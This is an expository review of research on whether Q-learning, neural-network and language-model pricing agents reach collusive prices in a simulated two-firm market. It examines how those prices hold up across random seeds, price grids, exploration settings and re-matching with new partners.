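# Do Collusive Prices Learned by AI Agents Survive Re-training, New Model Versions and Reworded Prompts?

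## The test market, the agents and the meanings of "stable"

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms keep their prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Each firm watches its rivals and avoids cutting its price because it expects them to respond with cuts of their own. Customers may pay as much as they would under an ordinary cartel, whose members agree on prices, but competition law typically targets explicit agreements.

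The topic expanded when firms began to use software to set prices. Older pricing programs follow rules that a person wrote. A reinforcement-learning program learns its own rule by trial and error, and a language model (a program trained on large bodies of text to follow written instructions) can set prices when given a few paragraphs of plain English. In simulated markets, reinforcement-learning and language-model agents often settle on high prices without being told to.

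Such a finding comes from runs, each of which is one complete training or simulation with its own random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. What happened in one run, or in a hundred runs of the same design, may not happen in a market. As Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) argue in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, a firm would normally train its algorithm offline, because random experiments with live prices cost money, and then release it among competitors it knows little about. Evidence from the training environment carries over only if the market resembles that environment. Language-model agents need no such training, but their behavior may change when a supplier replaces the model or an employee rewrites the instructions.

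### The pricing game

Much of this research uses the same test market, which *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set up for learning algorithms. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period, both firms post a price simultaneously, and consumers buy from one firm, the other or neither. Both firms then see the two prices before the next period begins. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices rather than quantities.

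The demand for firm 1's product follows the logit formula:

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a is the quality of the products, which is 2 for both. The term with a₀ = 0 stands for the option of buying nothing. μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to consumers. As μ shrinks towards zero, the products become perfect substitutes, and the slightest price difference moves every buyer to the firm with the lower price. Each unit costs c = 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per period.

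Two prices serve as benchmarks. The Nash price, about 1.473, is the price at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single period. It solves (p − c)(1 − q) = μ for both firms. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the firms' joint profit. A price above the Nash level is called supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

The monopoly price does not sustain itself, because either firm can earn more in a single period by undercutting it. If both firms charge 1.925, each earns about 0.337 per period. If one cuts its price to about 1.66, the most profitable reply for a single period, it earns about 0.412 and its rival's profit falls to about 0.201.

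The price cut is no longer profitable once the rival's reaction is counted. Suppose the rival responds by charging the Nash price for one period, the cutter does the same, and both then return to 1.925. In the punishment period each firm earns 0.223 instead of 0.337. With a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a unit of profit next period is worth 0.95 of a unit now, the cutter loses about 0.11 to gain about 0.07. If the rival went back to the Nash price for good, Calvano and colleagues calculate that the cut would be unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.4, and their baseline is 0.95.

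Both competitive and near-monopoly prices can therefore persist among patient firms that make no mistakes. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical theory of repeated games as a theory of existence and not of selection. The theory establishes which outcomes firms could sustain, but not which of them a given learning process will reach. Researchers have to run the process to find that out, so the conditions of the run are part of the evidence.

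### An agent that learns from a table

A tabular Q-learning agent is the simpler of the two kinds. It keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, it may face and a column for every price it may charge. The baseline design of Calvano and colleagues permits 15 prices, evenly spaced from about 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Because the state includes the rival's last price, the agent can follow a rule such as "if the rival has just cut, cut too", which an agent with no memory of past prices could not do.

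Each cell contains an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing well from then on. (The letter a here stands for an action, not for product quality.) After every period the agent revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, ·)]

The profit just earned is π, the discount factor is δ, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry in the row for the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, an old entry of 5.00, a profit of 0.304 and a highest entry of 5.20 in the row for s′, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.304 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. Learning in steps of this size, one cell at a time, takes hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

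An agent that always chose the price with the highest entry would never find out about the others, so in period t it picks a price at random with probability ε = exp(−βt) and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. When β = 0.000004, a value that Calvano and colleagues examine closely, about two choices in three are still random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than one in fifty after a million. With this β, random exploration alone updates each cell about 20 times on average.

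Under certain conditions, Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single learner in an unchanging environment. The proof does not cover two learners, because each one changes the other's environment as it learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore use a working criterion and stop a run when both agents' preferred prices in all 225 states have stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. The experimenter can then freeze the agents by switching off learning and exploration, so that their behavior in a test comes only from the policies they have already learned.

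### An agent that reads and writes

A language-model agent has no such table. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put one in charge of each firm in the same market and call the model once per firm and period. One call leaves no trace in the model for the next, so everything the agent is to know must stand in the text that it receives. That text contains:

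- the prompt prefix, the opening instructions that state the agent's goal and manner of working;
- the unit cost, and a sentence that discourages absurdly high prices;
- a record of up to 100 past periods, with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit;
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the period before.

The model answers with its observations, new contents for both files and a price. The new notes overwrite the old ones, so a plan is kept only if the model copies it into them. The text doesn't give the demand formula or mention that the competitor is also software. A run lasts 300 periods, a tiny fraction of what a Q-learner needs.

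The model itself does not change during such a run, so any adaptation comes through the growing price record and the changing notes. Some studies do change the model. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) trains small language models further by reinforcement learning in the pricing game, which adjusts the models' numerical weights. "Learning" therefore refers to two different processes in this literature, and a result about notes accumulating in a prompt is not evidence about training.

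The text given to agents varies too. Tran and Yu's own prompt supplies the last 30 periods and a single note of at most 60 words. Bichler and colleagues compare two kinds of agent. One reads raw price histories and names one price every period. The other reads a summary and gives each of several prices a probability, and a program then uses those probabilities to draw the prices for the next 25 periods. Agents built on the same model can therefore receive different information and make different kinds of decision, so a finding about "GPT-4" or "Qwen" is incomplete without a description of the set-up around the model.

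### Two indices for one outcome

To compare markets with different costs or currencies, researchers place an outcome on a scale between the two benchmarks. The price index is

(average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

and the profit index is the same ratio with profits in place of prices. Both are 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The names invite confusion. Calvano and colleagues report the profit version and call it the average profit gain. Eschenbaum and colleagues also use profits, but speak of a "collusion index". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give the same name to a ratio of prices.

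The price and profit measures can differ considerably. If both firms charge 1.70, each earns about 0.304 per period, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The price is then about 0.50 of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level ((1.70 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)), while profit is about 0.71 of the way.

| Price charged by both firms | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit index |
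|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.272 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 0.333 | 1.17 | 0.96 |

Profit rises steeply as the price increases from the Nash level, then levels off near the monopoly price, where it peaks. A price halfway between the two therefore yields much more than half of the possible profit gain. If firms price above the monopoly level, their price index is above 1 but their profit index is below 1.

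The price and profit indices can also differ because the firms charge different prices. If one firm charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, the average price is again 1.70 and the price index again 0.50, but most buyers go to the cheaper firm and the average profit drops to about 0.255, a profit index of 0.28. Readers who compare a price index from one study with a profit index from another may therefore think the agents behaved differently when only the measures differ.

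Neither benchmark lies exactly on the 15-point price grid. Calvano and colleagues note that the profit index would be about 0.12 if both firms charged the grid price just above Nash, and about −0.02 if both charged the one just below Nash. A reading of 0.1 from a Q-learning experiment is therefore not evidence of collusion, because the spacing of the prices alone could explain it.

### What may change

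The conditions under which a result was obtained can change in six ways, and these changes affect the two kinds of agent differently.

| Change | Q-learning agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Other exploratory prices, another starting state | Other random choices of words |
| Partner | A rival from another run, or another algorithm | A rival with another model, prompt or algorithm |
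| Further learning | Updating resumes after the agent has settled | More training changes the model's weights |
| Model version | No direct counterpart; new learning settings come closest | The supplier replaces the model |
| Wording | Does not apply | New instructions with the same goal |
| Units | No effect if the price grid scales as well | New digits in the text, same market |

Setting a seed gives more control over a Q-learning agent than over a language model. A Q-learning run is an ordinary simulation, so the same code with the same seed should reproduce it. Tran and Yu assign a seed to every language-model call, but note that OpenAI's interface supports seeds only on a best-effort basis, so a repeated call may return a different text.

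Only the change of units has an exact prediction. Multiplying a, a₀, μ and c by ten is equivalent to switching to a currency worth a tenth as much. Every price and profit at a given outcome grows tenfold, while quantities and the indices stay the same. The price halfway between 14.73 and 19.25 is now 17.00. Any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, keeps its index. But an agent that always charges its cost plus 0.50 has a price index of 0.06 in the original currency and −0.94 in the new one. If the index shifts with the currency, the agent is responding to the digits rather than to the market. Fish and colleagues vary the currency unit across their runs because a language model may not treat 1.70 and 17.00 as the same price.

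### Three claims that "stable" can make

Calling a collusive result stable may mean that the average price recurs, that the strategy recurs, or that the strategy works against a new opponent. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily establish the others.

"Stable" can mean that the average price recurs, so that new runs under the same or slightly altered conditions give a similar mean price index. This is the easiest of the three meanings to check, but an average can hide large differences between runs. The mean index is 0.5 if twenty runs all end halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, but it is also 0.5 if ten runs end at the Nash price and ten at the monopoly price.

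A Q-learner's strategy is its whole table of preferred prices, one for each of the 225 states. Once two agents settle on constant prices, only one of those states occurs. The other 224 are off-path, meaning that they do not arise in settled play. The period after a price cut is an example. Two runs can end at the same price and differ in every off-path entry. Those entries determine whether there is enforcement, which means any response by the rival that makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues stress this point because a high price can also come from a failure to optimise, with each firm passing over a profitable cut that nobody would have punished. To see the off-path part of a strategy, experimenters override one agent's price for a period and watch the rival, a test known as a forced deviation.

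Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a distinction from experimental economics between partner and stranger designs. If researchers test each agent only with the partner it trained with, they cannot tell whether its strategy would also work with other agents or is a convention specific to that pair. Re-matching, which pairs agents from different training runs, can distinguish the two. Eschenbaum and colleagues formalize this idea by indexing each policy by the context in which the agent learned it. They then compare what agent 1 earns against a rival from its own context with what it earns against a rival from another.

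A pricing convention learned by one pair of agents could fail when its members are matched with agents from another pair. Suppose that one pair has settled at 1.70 and another at 1.85. Each frozen agent has a well-trained response to its own pair's prices. If we match one agent from each pair, then in the next period both look up a state, 1.70 against 1.85, that neither pair visits in settled play. Their prices then depend on whatever table entries early exploration left for that state.

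An agent's price can also change while its strategy stays the same. An agent that copies its rival's last price follows a rule that can punish undercutting by any rival, but if it meets one that charges 1.50, its own price will be 1.50 one period later. An agent that always charges 1.70 will keep its price against any partner, in every run, but will never punish undercutting.

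## Training again from scratch: random seeds and learning settings

The simplest way to check a result from a learning experiment is to repeat the experiment with another seed. The market, the price grid and the learning rule stay the same, but two Q-learning agents gather different experiences and so fill in their tables differently.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents from scratch in the standard test market. They trained each pair for two million periods, then froze both agents and measured their long-run prices. The mean price index was 0.668, equivalent to a price of about 1.775. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.184, or about 0.08 in price. Neighbouring prices on the 15-point grid are about 0.04 apart, so a typical pair ended roughly two grid steps from the mean.

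A population of this size gives the mean to within about 0.01, but a single pair's price index can be far from it. The same paper also reports a price index of 0.642 for one pair trained for ten million periods. Pairs with the shorter training vary so much that this one result cannot show whether longer training raises prices, lowers them or has no effect.

### How runs end

A frozen pair's next prices depend only on the two prices it last charged, and the grid allows only 225 combinations. Within 225 periods the agents therefore return to a combination they have already charged, and from then on they repeat the same sequence. About 60% of the 1,024 pairs settled on a single combination, so their prices stayed constant, and the rest cycled through two or more.

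Eschenbaum and colleagues break down their runs more finely, by whether the two agents charged equal prices, charged constant but unequal prices, or cycled between prices. They trained 250 pairs of agents at each of eight cost levels, with a grid of 20 prices from about 1.36 to 2.74. They stopped a run once the agents' preferred prices had held steady for 100,000 periods, which took more than two million periods on average.

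| Unit cost | Mean profit index | Standard deviation | Equal prices | Unequal prices | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 79 | 52 | 119 |
| 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 89 | 51 | 110 |
| 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 159 | 20 | 71 |
| 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 171 | 23 | 56 |
| 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 168 | 36 | 46 |
| 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 164 | 49 | 37 |
| 1.60 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 156 | 50 | 44 |
| 1.70 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 154 | 52 | 44 |

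These profit indices are higher than the price index of 0.668 mostly because they measure profit rather than price. Two firms that both charged 1.775 in the standard market would have a profit index of about 0.87.

The eight rows describe economically the same game. Eschenbaum and colleagues raise product quality along with cost, so the Nash and monopoly prices rise by the same amount as the cost, and profits at both benchmarks do not change. Only the price grid stays fixed. At a cost of 1.00, the Nash price is near the bottom of the grid and most of the available prices are above it, while at a cost of 1.70, the monopoly price is near the top and most of the available prices are below Nash. The grid's position relative to the benchmark prices alone changes the mean profit index by up to 0.17, and the share of runs that cycle ranges from 15% to 48%.

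The position of the grid also affects how surprising the high profits are. At the three lowest cost levels, agents that pick prices at random already earn more than the Nash profit, so, as Eschenbaum and colleagues acknowledge, high profits at those levels are not very remarkable. At costs of 1.30 and above, random pricing earns less than the Nash profit, yet trained pairs still reach mean indices between 0.70 and 0.87, so a grid that makes high profits easy cannot explain those results.

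Eschenbaum and colleagues also describe two pairs of agents whose training differed only in the random seed. Both pairs settled at the same high price, but their off-path strategies differ. One pair returns to this price from every combination of starting prices, while the other ends up at different prices or in a cycle from some combinations.

### A finer price grid

Fifteen prices is a small number for a real seller. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso refined the grid in steps from 15 to 200 prices, kept its range and the two million training periods unchanged, and trained 1,024 pairs at each size. Prices fell at every step. The table also shows the number of cells in each agent's table and the number of training periods per cell.

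| Prices on the grid | Cells per agent | Training periods per cell | Mean price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The standard deviation across seeds also fell, from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200, so almost every pair on a fine grid ended at the same price.

The paper attributes the fall to the way exploration fades. As random choices become rarer, the agents visit fewer and fewer situations, and the remaining cells keep their starting values or reflect only a few experiences. A finer grid spreads the same amount of exploration over many more cells, which makes coordination harder to learn.

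A more specific possibility is that the fine-grid agents learn only how to price against a random rival, because each agent's rival chooses almost at random early in training. With the standard demand formula, the most profitable reply to a rival equally likely to pick any price in this range is about 1.58, a price index of 0.23. Pairs with 100 or 200 prices reach almost exactly that index. Frick (2026) argues in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the best response to a randomly pricing rival cannot be a collusive strategy, because the agent cannot affect what that rival charges next. Starting values could have the same effect as early exploration if they are calculated for a random rival, as those of Eschenbaum and colleagues are.

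If this is right, the experiment does not isolate the effect of a finer grid, because each cell also gets less training. A 200-price grid would need about 4.7 billion periods to get as much training per cell as the 15-price grid. It is not known whether agents would then return to an index near 0.64.

The pairs trained on the coarse 15-price grid also differ slightly from those in the main population, although the grid and training length are the same. Their mean is 0.64 and their standard deviation is 0.13, compared with 0.668 and 0.184 in the main population. With 1,024 pairs in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation, so some detail of the training or measurement probably differs. Such details could also produce gaps of a few hundredths between studies, so those gaps deserve little weight.

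### Taking turns

In Klein's (2018) *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, two Q-learning agents set prices in turn rather than simultaneously, because Klein considered competing programs unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. Each firm's price stays fixed while the other responds, so an agent only needs to know its rival's current price. With 15 prices, its table would have 225 cells instead of 3,375.

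When only a few prices were available, Klein's agents often reached collusive equilibria in which a price cut led to punishment. With more prices, they increasingly ended in Edgeworth cycles, in which firms undercut each other little by little until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting begins again.

Price cycles are more likely on a fine price grid because a firm can win customers with a very small cut, giving up little on each sale. Once prices are so low that another cut would earn almost nothing, a firm can earn more by raising its price sharply and letting its rival undercut it from there. Klein found that the cycles were generally not equilibria, though the average price still exceeded the competitive level.

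A finer grid therefore weakens constant high prices under both kinds of timing. Agents that move simultaneously instead settle close to a single low price, while agents that take turns end up cycling between prices.

### Learning about prices that nobody charged

A standard Q-learning agent updates only the table cell it has just used, so when two agents both charge 1.925, neither learns that cutting its own price to 1.66 would have earned it a profit of 0.412 instead of 0.337.

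Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied agents that also calculate, after each period, what other prices would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update the cells for those prices too. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) report in *Learning to Charge More* that these agents price competitively, while agents in the same study that learn only from their own actions can keep prices close to the monopoly level.

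The reason is easy to see for agents that maximise only current-period profit, the case that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite. After one period at 1.925, the entry for 1.66 starts to rise towards 0.412, and the agent soon chooses that price. Its rival then calculates that a still lower price would have earned more, and the cuts continue until they reach the Nash price, where neither agent gains from another. This result may not carry over unchanged to agents that also count future profit, because the demand formula shows what a price cut would have earned in the current period but not how the rival would have reacted later.

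### Exploration and lock-in

Exploration is the other way for an agent to discover that undercutting is profitable. According to Chica and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. Chica and colleagues also prove that too little exploration can make a high price permanent.

Their agents start with a table of zeros and explore until a set date, choosing each price with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the price's entry in the table. Prices with higher entries are therefore more likely, and a larger β makes the choice more random. Suppose both agents happen to draw 1.925 in every exploratory period. In the state where both have just charged 1.925, the first update at a learning rate of 0.15 raises the entry for 1.925 from 0 to about 0.05, while every other entry in that row is still zero.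 When exploration ends, both agents pick the price with the highest entry, 1.925, and earn a positive profit, which raises its entry further. The entry for undercutting stays at zero because neither agent ever tries it.

More generally, the authors show that a price persists after exploration if two conditions hold for each firm:

- The price has the highest entry both in the state that the firms are in when exploration ends and in the state where both firms have just charged it.
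- In the state where both have just charged it, no other entry exceeds the value of earning that price's profit forever, which is π/(1 − δ).

At the monopoly price, π/(1 − δ) is 0.337/0.05, or about 6.74. To see why the second condition matters, suppose that an agent's entry for 1.925 is 7.0 and its entry for 1.66 is 6.9. The agent initially charges 1.925, but as it learns, the entry for 1.925 falls towards 6.74. Once that entry drops below 6.9, the agent undercuts by charging 1.66. If the entry for 1.66 had been 6.5, the agent would have kept charging 1.925.

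Neither condition requires the entry for undercutting to be accurate, so an agent can be badly wrong about a price cut and never correct the error. The same argument applies to any other profitable price, including the Nash price. Two runs with identical settings and starting tables can therefore lock into different prices because their early random choices differed. This is a theoretical explanation for the spread across seeds.

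The theory does not establish how often each outcome occurs. Its lower bound on the probability of lock-in from a table of zeros is based only on the path where both firms charge the same price throughout exploration. With two firms and 15 prices, this bound is at most 1 in 50,625. Chica and colleagues also prove that lock-in can occur from random starting values, but their proof requires the learning rates to sum to less than 0.25 over the exploration phase. At the usual rate of 0.15, the sum exceeds this limit after two periods. The standard simulations explore for hundreds of thousands of periods, so the proof does not cover them.

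The two conditions for persistence also apply when exploration fades out quickly enough instead of stopping at a set time. After long exploration, however, the agents have tried price cuts many times, so a low entry for undercutting may reflect how the rival reacted rather than a lack of experience.

At least three kinds of strategy can produce the same settled price. Chica and colleagues describe tables that make both firms charge the high price whatever happened before, switch to the competitive price forever after any deviation, or drop to the competitive price and climb back in steps. Researchers disagree about which of these best describes the pairs of tables that simulations produce.

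### Starting values

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) shows how starting values can lead agents to stop competing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simplified version of the pricing problem, each player either cooperates, which resembles charging a high price, or defects, which resembles undercutting. A player always does better in a single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

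Consider an example in which mutual defection pays each player 2 per round, mutual cooperation pays 3.6 and the discount factor is 0.6. Defecting together forever is then worth 2/0.4 = 5, and cooperating together forever is worth 9. Suppose the agents begin with these entries:

| What both players did last round | Entry for defecting | Entry for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | 6 | 5.5 |
| Cooperated | 8 | 7 |

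Both agents start by defecting, because they estimate the value of defecting at 6 and of cooperating at 5.5. With experience, the first estimate falls towards 5, and once it is below 5.5 they try cooperating. After a round of cooperation, their estimates are 8 for defecting and 7 for cooperating, so they defect again in the next round. The agents now alternate between the two choices. Defecting as part of this alternation is worth only 6.5, so the estimate of 8 gradually falls too. When it drops below 7, the agents continue to cooperate after a round of cooperation. Their estimate for cooperating then rises towards 9, so they have no reason to switch back.

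The agents have learned the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy. They cooperate if both made the same choice in the last round and defect if their choices differed. Whether they learn this strategy depends on the starting values. If the entry of 5.5 had been 4.5, the entry for defecting would never have fallen below it, and the agents would have defected forever.

The agents in this example don't explore. Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that do explore still reach cooperation with high probability if the exploration rate and learning rate are small enough. They also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of several combinations of the two rates. Cooperation was more common when both were small, and it disappeared when the agents took the action with the lower entry 20% of the time.

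An important limitation of the proof by Bertrand and colleagues is that both players share one table, so they cannot fail by learning incompatible strategies, as two separate agents could. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but the proof does not cover that case.

Less exploration makes cooperation more likely in these experiments, but in the grid experiment less exploration per cell was associated with lower prices. The two findings are compatible because an agent that explores little depends heavily on its starting values and first experiences, which may favour either high or low prices.

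### Neural-network agents

Tables become impractical when there are many prices, so some researchers replace them with neural networks. Frick uses a method called soft actor-critic in the standard test market. One network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price would be in each situation. Another, the actor, uses these estimates to choose a probability distribution over prices. The agents can charge any price within the permitted range, and charging 1.70 also changes their estimates for 1.69 and 1.71. They keep varying their prices at random during training, but can vary them less in situations where one price is clearly best.

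This makes learning much faster. Frick trained pairs of agents with 100 different seeds for 50,000 periods each, whereas tabular agents need about a million periods. At one period per hour, 50,000 periods would still take almost six years.

The profit index at the end of training varied widely across seeds, from 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. Only about one run in ten exceeded 0.50. On average, the trained pairs earned less than two agents choosing prices uniformly at random would have, for which Frick gives an index of 0.40.

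Frick also froze the agents and forced each of them to undercut for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. His abstract presents this as 36% of simulations, but the tests cover both agents in each pair separately, so the share of pairs in which neither agent could gain may be smaller. An unprofitable cut is also not enough to establish collusion, because the figure was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level and there was little to gain from any change. But when undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually far below 1%, so many of these pairs were close to having no incentive to undercut.

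Changing the algorithm had a larger effect than changing its settings, which mainly affected how many pairs passed. With proximal policy optimisation, another common neural-network method, Frick's agents learned faster and earned higher profits, reaching profit indices above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods. However, they charged high prices regardless of what the rival did and did not learn to punish price cuts. Adding a third soft actor-critic firm lowered the mean profit index to about 0.25.

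Bertrand and colleagues obtained a more uniform result in the prisoner's dilemma with deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. On average across several seeds, their agents moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. But their agents had three advantages that Frick's pairs lacked: the game has only two actions, each agent played against a copy of itself, and the researchers first trained it against a random opponent to give it suitable starting values.

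### Regularities across seeds and settings

Average prices or profits above the Nash level recur in all of these pricing experiments, except when agents learn from calculated profits. Such results can arise without any coordination. Agents that choose at random from the standard 15-point grid charge 1.70 on average, which gives a price index of 0.50. The 1,024 tabular pairs are clearly above this level, with a mean of 0.668, while pairs with 200 prices are well below it, at 0.23. Comparing the index with random pricing on the same grid therefore helps to show what training has added.

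The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that patient tabular agents reach high average prices or profits with new seeds when they move simultaneously, choose from 15 or 20 prices and train for around two million periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find this, as do Eschenbaum and colleagues, who use a different grid and stopping rule. The exact price and the strategy behind it vary from run to run. Whether prices stay constant or cycle can also depend on the seed, and the share of runs that cycle depends on the design. Prices cycle in between 15% and 48% of runs in the cost experiments, while none of Frick's frozen pairs settled into a cycle.

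## Trained agents that meet a new partner

The runs described so far pair each agent with its training partner. Re-matching tests whether prices also stay high when the agent faces a new partner.

### The re-matching test

The test has six steps:

1. Train many pairs of agents separately, each pair with its own seed.
2. Freeze every agent.
3. Match an agent from one pair with an agent from another.
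4. Choose starting prices for the new pair, either at random or by going through every possible combination.
5. Let the two agents set prices until the prices repeat, and calculate the price or profit index.
6. Compare the result with the index that the agents reached with their training partners.

Step 4 could bias the comparison, because the original partners reached their high price after a long shared history, while the new pair starts from arbitrary prices. But the starting point makes no difference for most trained pairs. Calvano and colleagues report that 92% of their pairs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible states. If a new pair ends up at much lower prices, the change of partner is therefore a better explanation than the starting prices.

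Eschenbaum and colleagues define a context as a seed and the parameters of the market, such as the firms' costs. They train two pairs of agents in two different contexts, then place one agent from each pair in a third, with a new seed and random starting prices. If the training contexts differ only in their seeds, the test isolates the effect of an unfamiliar rival. If they also differ in costs, the test shows what happens when a firm has trained against a rival with different costs from its actual competitor.

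### Prices between strangers

When agents met partners whose training differed only in the random seed, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that the mean profit index fell from between 0.70 and 0.87 to roughly zero, the Nash level. The result was the same over the first 1,000 periods and after the frozen agents' prices had settled. Extra time could hardly have changed it, because a frozen pair on their 20-price grid must begin to repeat its prices within 400 periods.

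Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a larger test in 2026 with the standard 15-price grid. They drew 2,000 random matchings from their 1,024 trained pairs and averaged the long-run price of each matching over all 225 starting states. The mean price index was 0.669 with the training partner and 0.134 with a new partner, a fall of 80%. The mean price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, and 7.4% of the matchings had an average price below the Nash price.

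The strangers even charge less than agents that pick prices at random, which average 1.70, probably because training leaves agents with low prices in many situations outside their settled pattern. Calvano and colleagues mapped one trained pair state by state and found that, from any combination of prices other than the settled one, prices first moved to low levels and then climbed back. Two strangers can easily make the downward move because each lowers its price in an unfamiliar situation. But the original partners learned the steps of the climb back together, and a new partner may not take the matching steps.

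The average price can be near the Nash level even when some matchings settle elsewhere. In the experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the strangers' prices were split between the bottom of the grid and a wide band above it. This split helps reconcile their price index of 0.134 with the profit index near zero that Eschenbaum and colleagues found. If one firm charges 1.43 and the other 1.64, the price index is about 0.14 but the profit index is about 0.06. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) even observed profits below the competitive level when they matched independently trained Q-learning agents without further learning.

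### Agreeing on a price without agreeing on a strategy

Agents that fail to collude with a new partner must differ in something other than their usual price, because they fail even when their original pairs had settled on the same price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked at these matchings separately and found a mean price index of 0.138, practically the same as for all matchings.

In a made-up example of the problem, two agents each choose a High or Low price every period. Each agent sees the prices both chose in the last period and follows one of two rules.

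| Prices in the last period | Rule A charges | Rule B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both High | High | High |
| Both Low | High | Low |
| One High, one Low | Low | Low |

Rule A is the win-stay, lose-shift strategy that some agents learn in the prisoner's dilemma. Once two agents that follow it both charge High, they keep doing so. If one of them cuts its price, both charge Low in the next period, then High in the period after that. Two agents that follow Rule B also keep charging High, but after a single price cut they charge Low forever. An observer therefore can't tell the two pairs apart until an agent cuts its price.

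Now match an agent that follows Rule A with one that follows Rule B. If both start at High, they stay there. After a price cut by either agent, the following happens:

- In the next period, both charge Low, because their last prices differed.
- Rule A then prescribes High, because both prices were the same. Rule B prescribes Low, because they were not both High.
- Their prices now differ again, so both return to Low.

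The pair alternates between Low-Low and High-Low and never returns to High-High. If High is the monopoly price and Low is the Nash price in the standard test market, the agent with Rule A earns about 0.170 per period on average, less than the Nash profit of 0.223, while its rival earns about 0.295. The price index is 0.25 and the profit index is about 0.09, although both agents came from pairs that charged the monopoly price.

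The example also shows why experimenters need to vary the starting prices. Starting this pair at High-High would show no loss, but the other three starting combinations all lead to the low cycle. The same applies to full-sized tables. Suppose both agents in each of two trained pairs settled on a constant price of 1.77. An agent from one pair and an agent from the other will keep charging 1.77 if they start there. A mean index of 0.138 over all starting states suggests that few other starts lead them to that price.

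Eschenbaum and colleagues swapped partners between the two pairs described earlier, which had settled on the same high price. Each new pair could reach several outcomes, depending on its starting prices, and the researchers report that none of them was the original high price. But two new partners that both start at that price should keep it, so the finding presumably means that no other starting combination led there.

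### Overfitting to one partner

Machine-learning researchers call this problem overfitting, which means that a system adapts so closely to the examples it learned from that it performs badly on new ones. For a pricing agent, the partner's behavior is a large part of those examples. Eschenbaum and colleagues cite *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), which showed that agents commonly overfit to the policies of the agents they train with. Pricing agents thus share this weakness with learning agents in other games that require coordination.

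One remedy is to train an agent with several partners. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, compared this with single-partner training in a randomised experiment. Four agents traded in 16 parallel markets with 33 possible prices. In some runs each agent kept one partner for all 8,000 periods, and in others a random draw re-paired the four agents about every 50 periods. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-table set the prices when the frozen agents were tested.

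Keeping the same partner raised the profit index, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. A stable partnership therefore helps agents reach high profits in the first place. But when agents could see their rivals' prices, much of the effect came from faster learning. By the end of their training, the difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.46), so it may have disappeared.

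Arslan and colleagues then froze the agents that had trained with one partner throughout and matched them with agents they had not trained with. Their profit index fell by 0.18 on average. It fell by 0.33 among agents that could see their rivals' prices and by 0.02 among those that could not.

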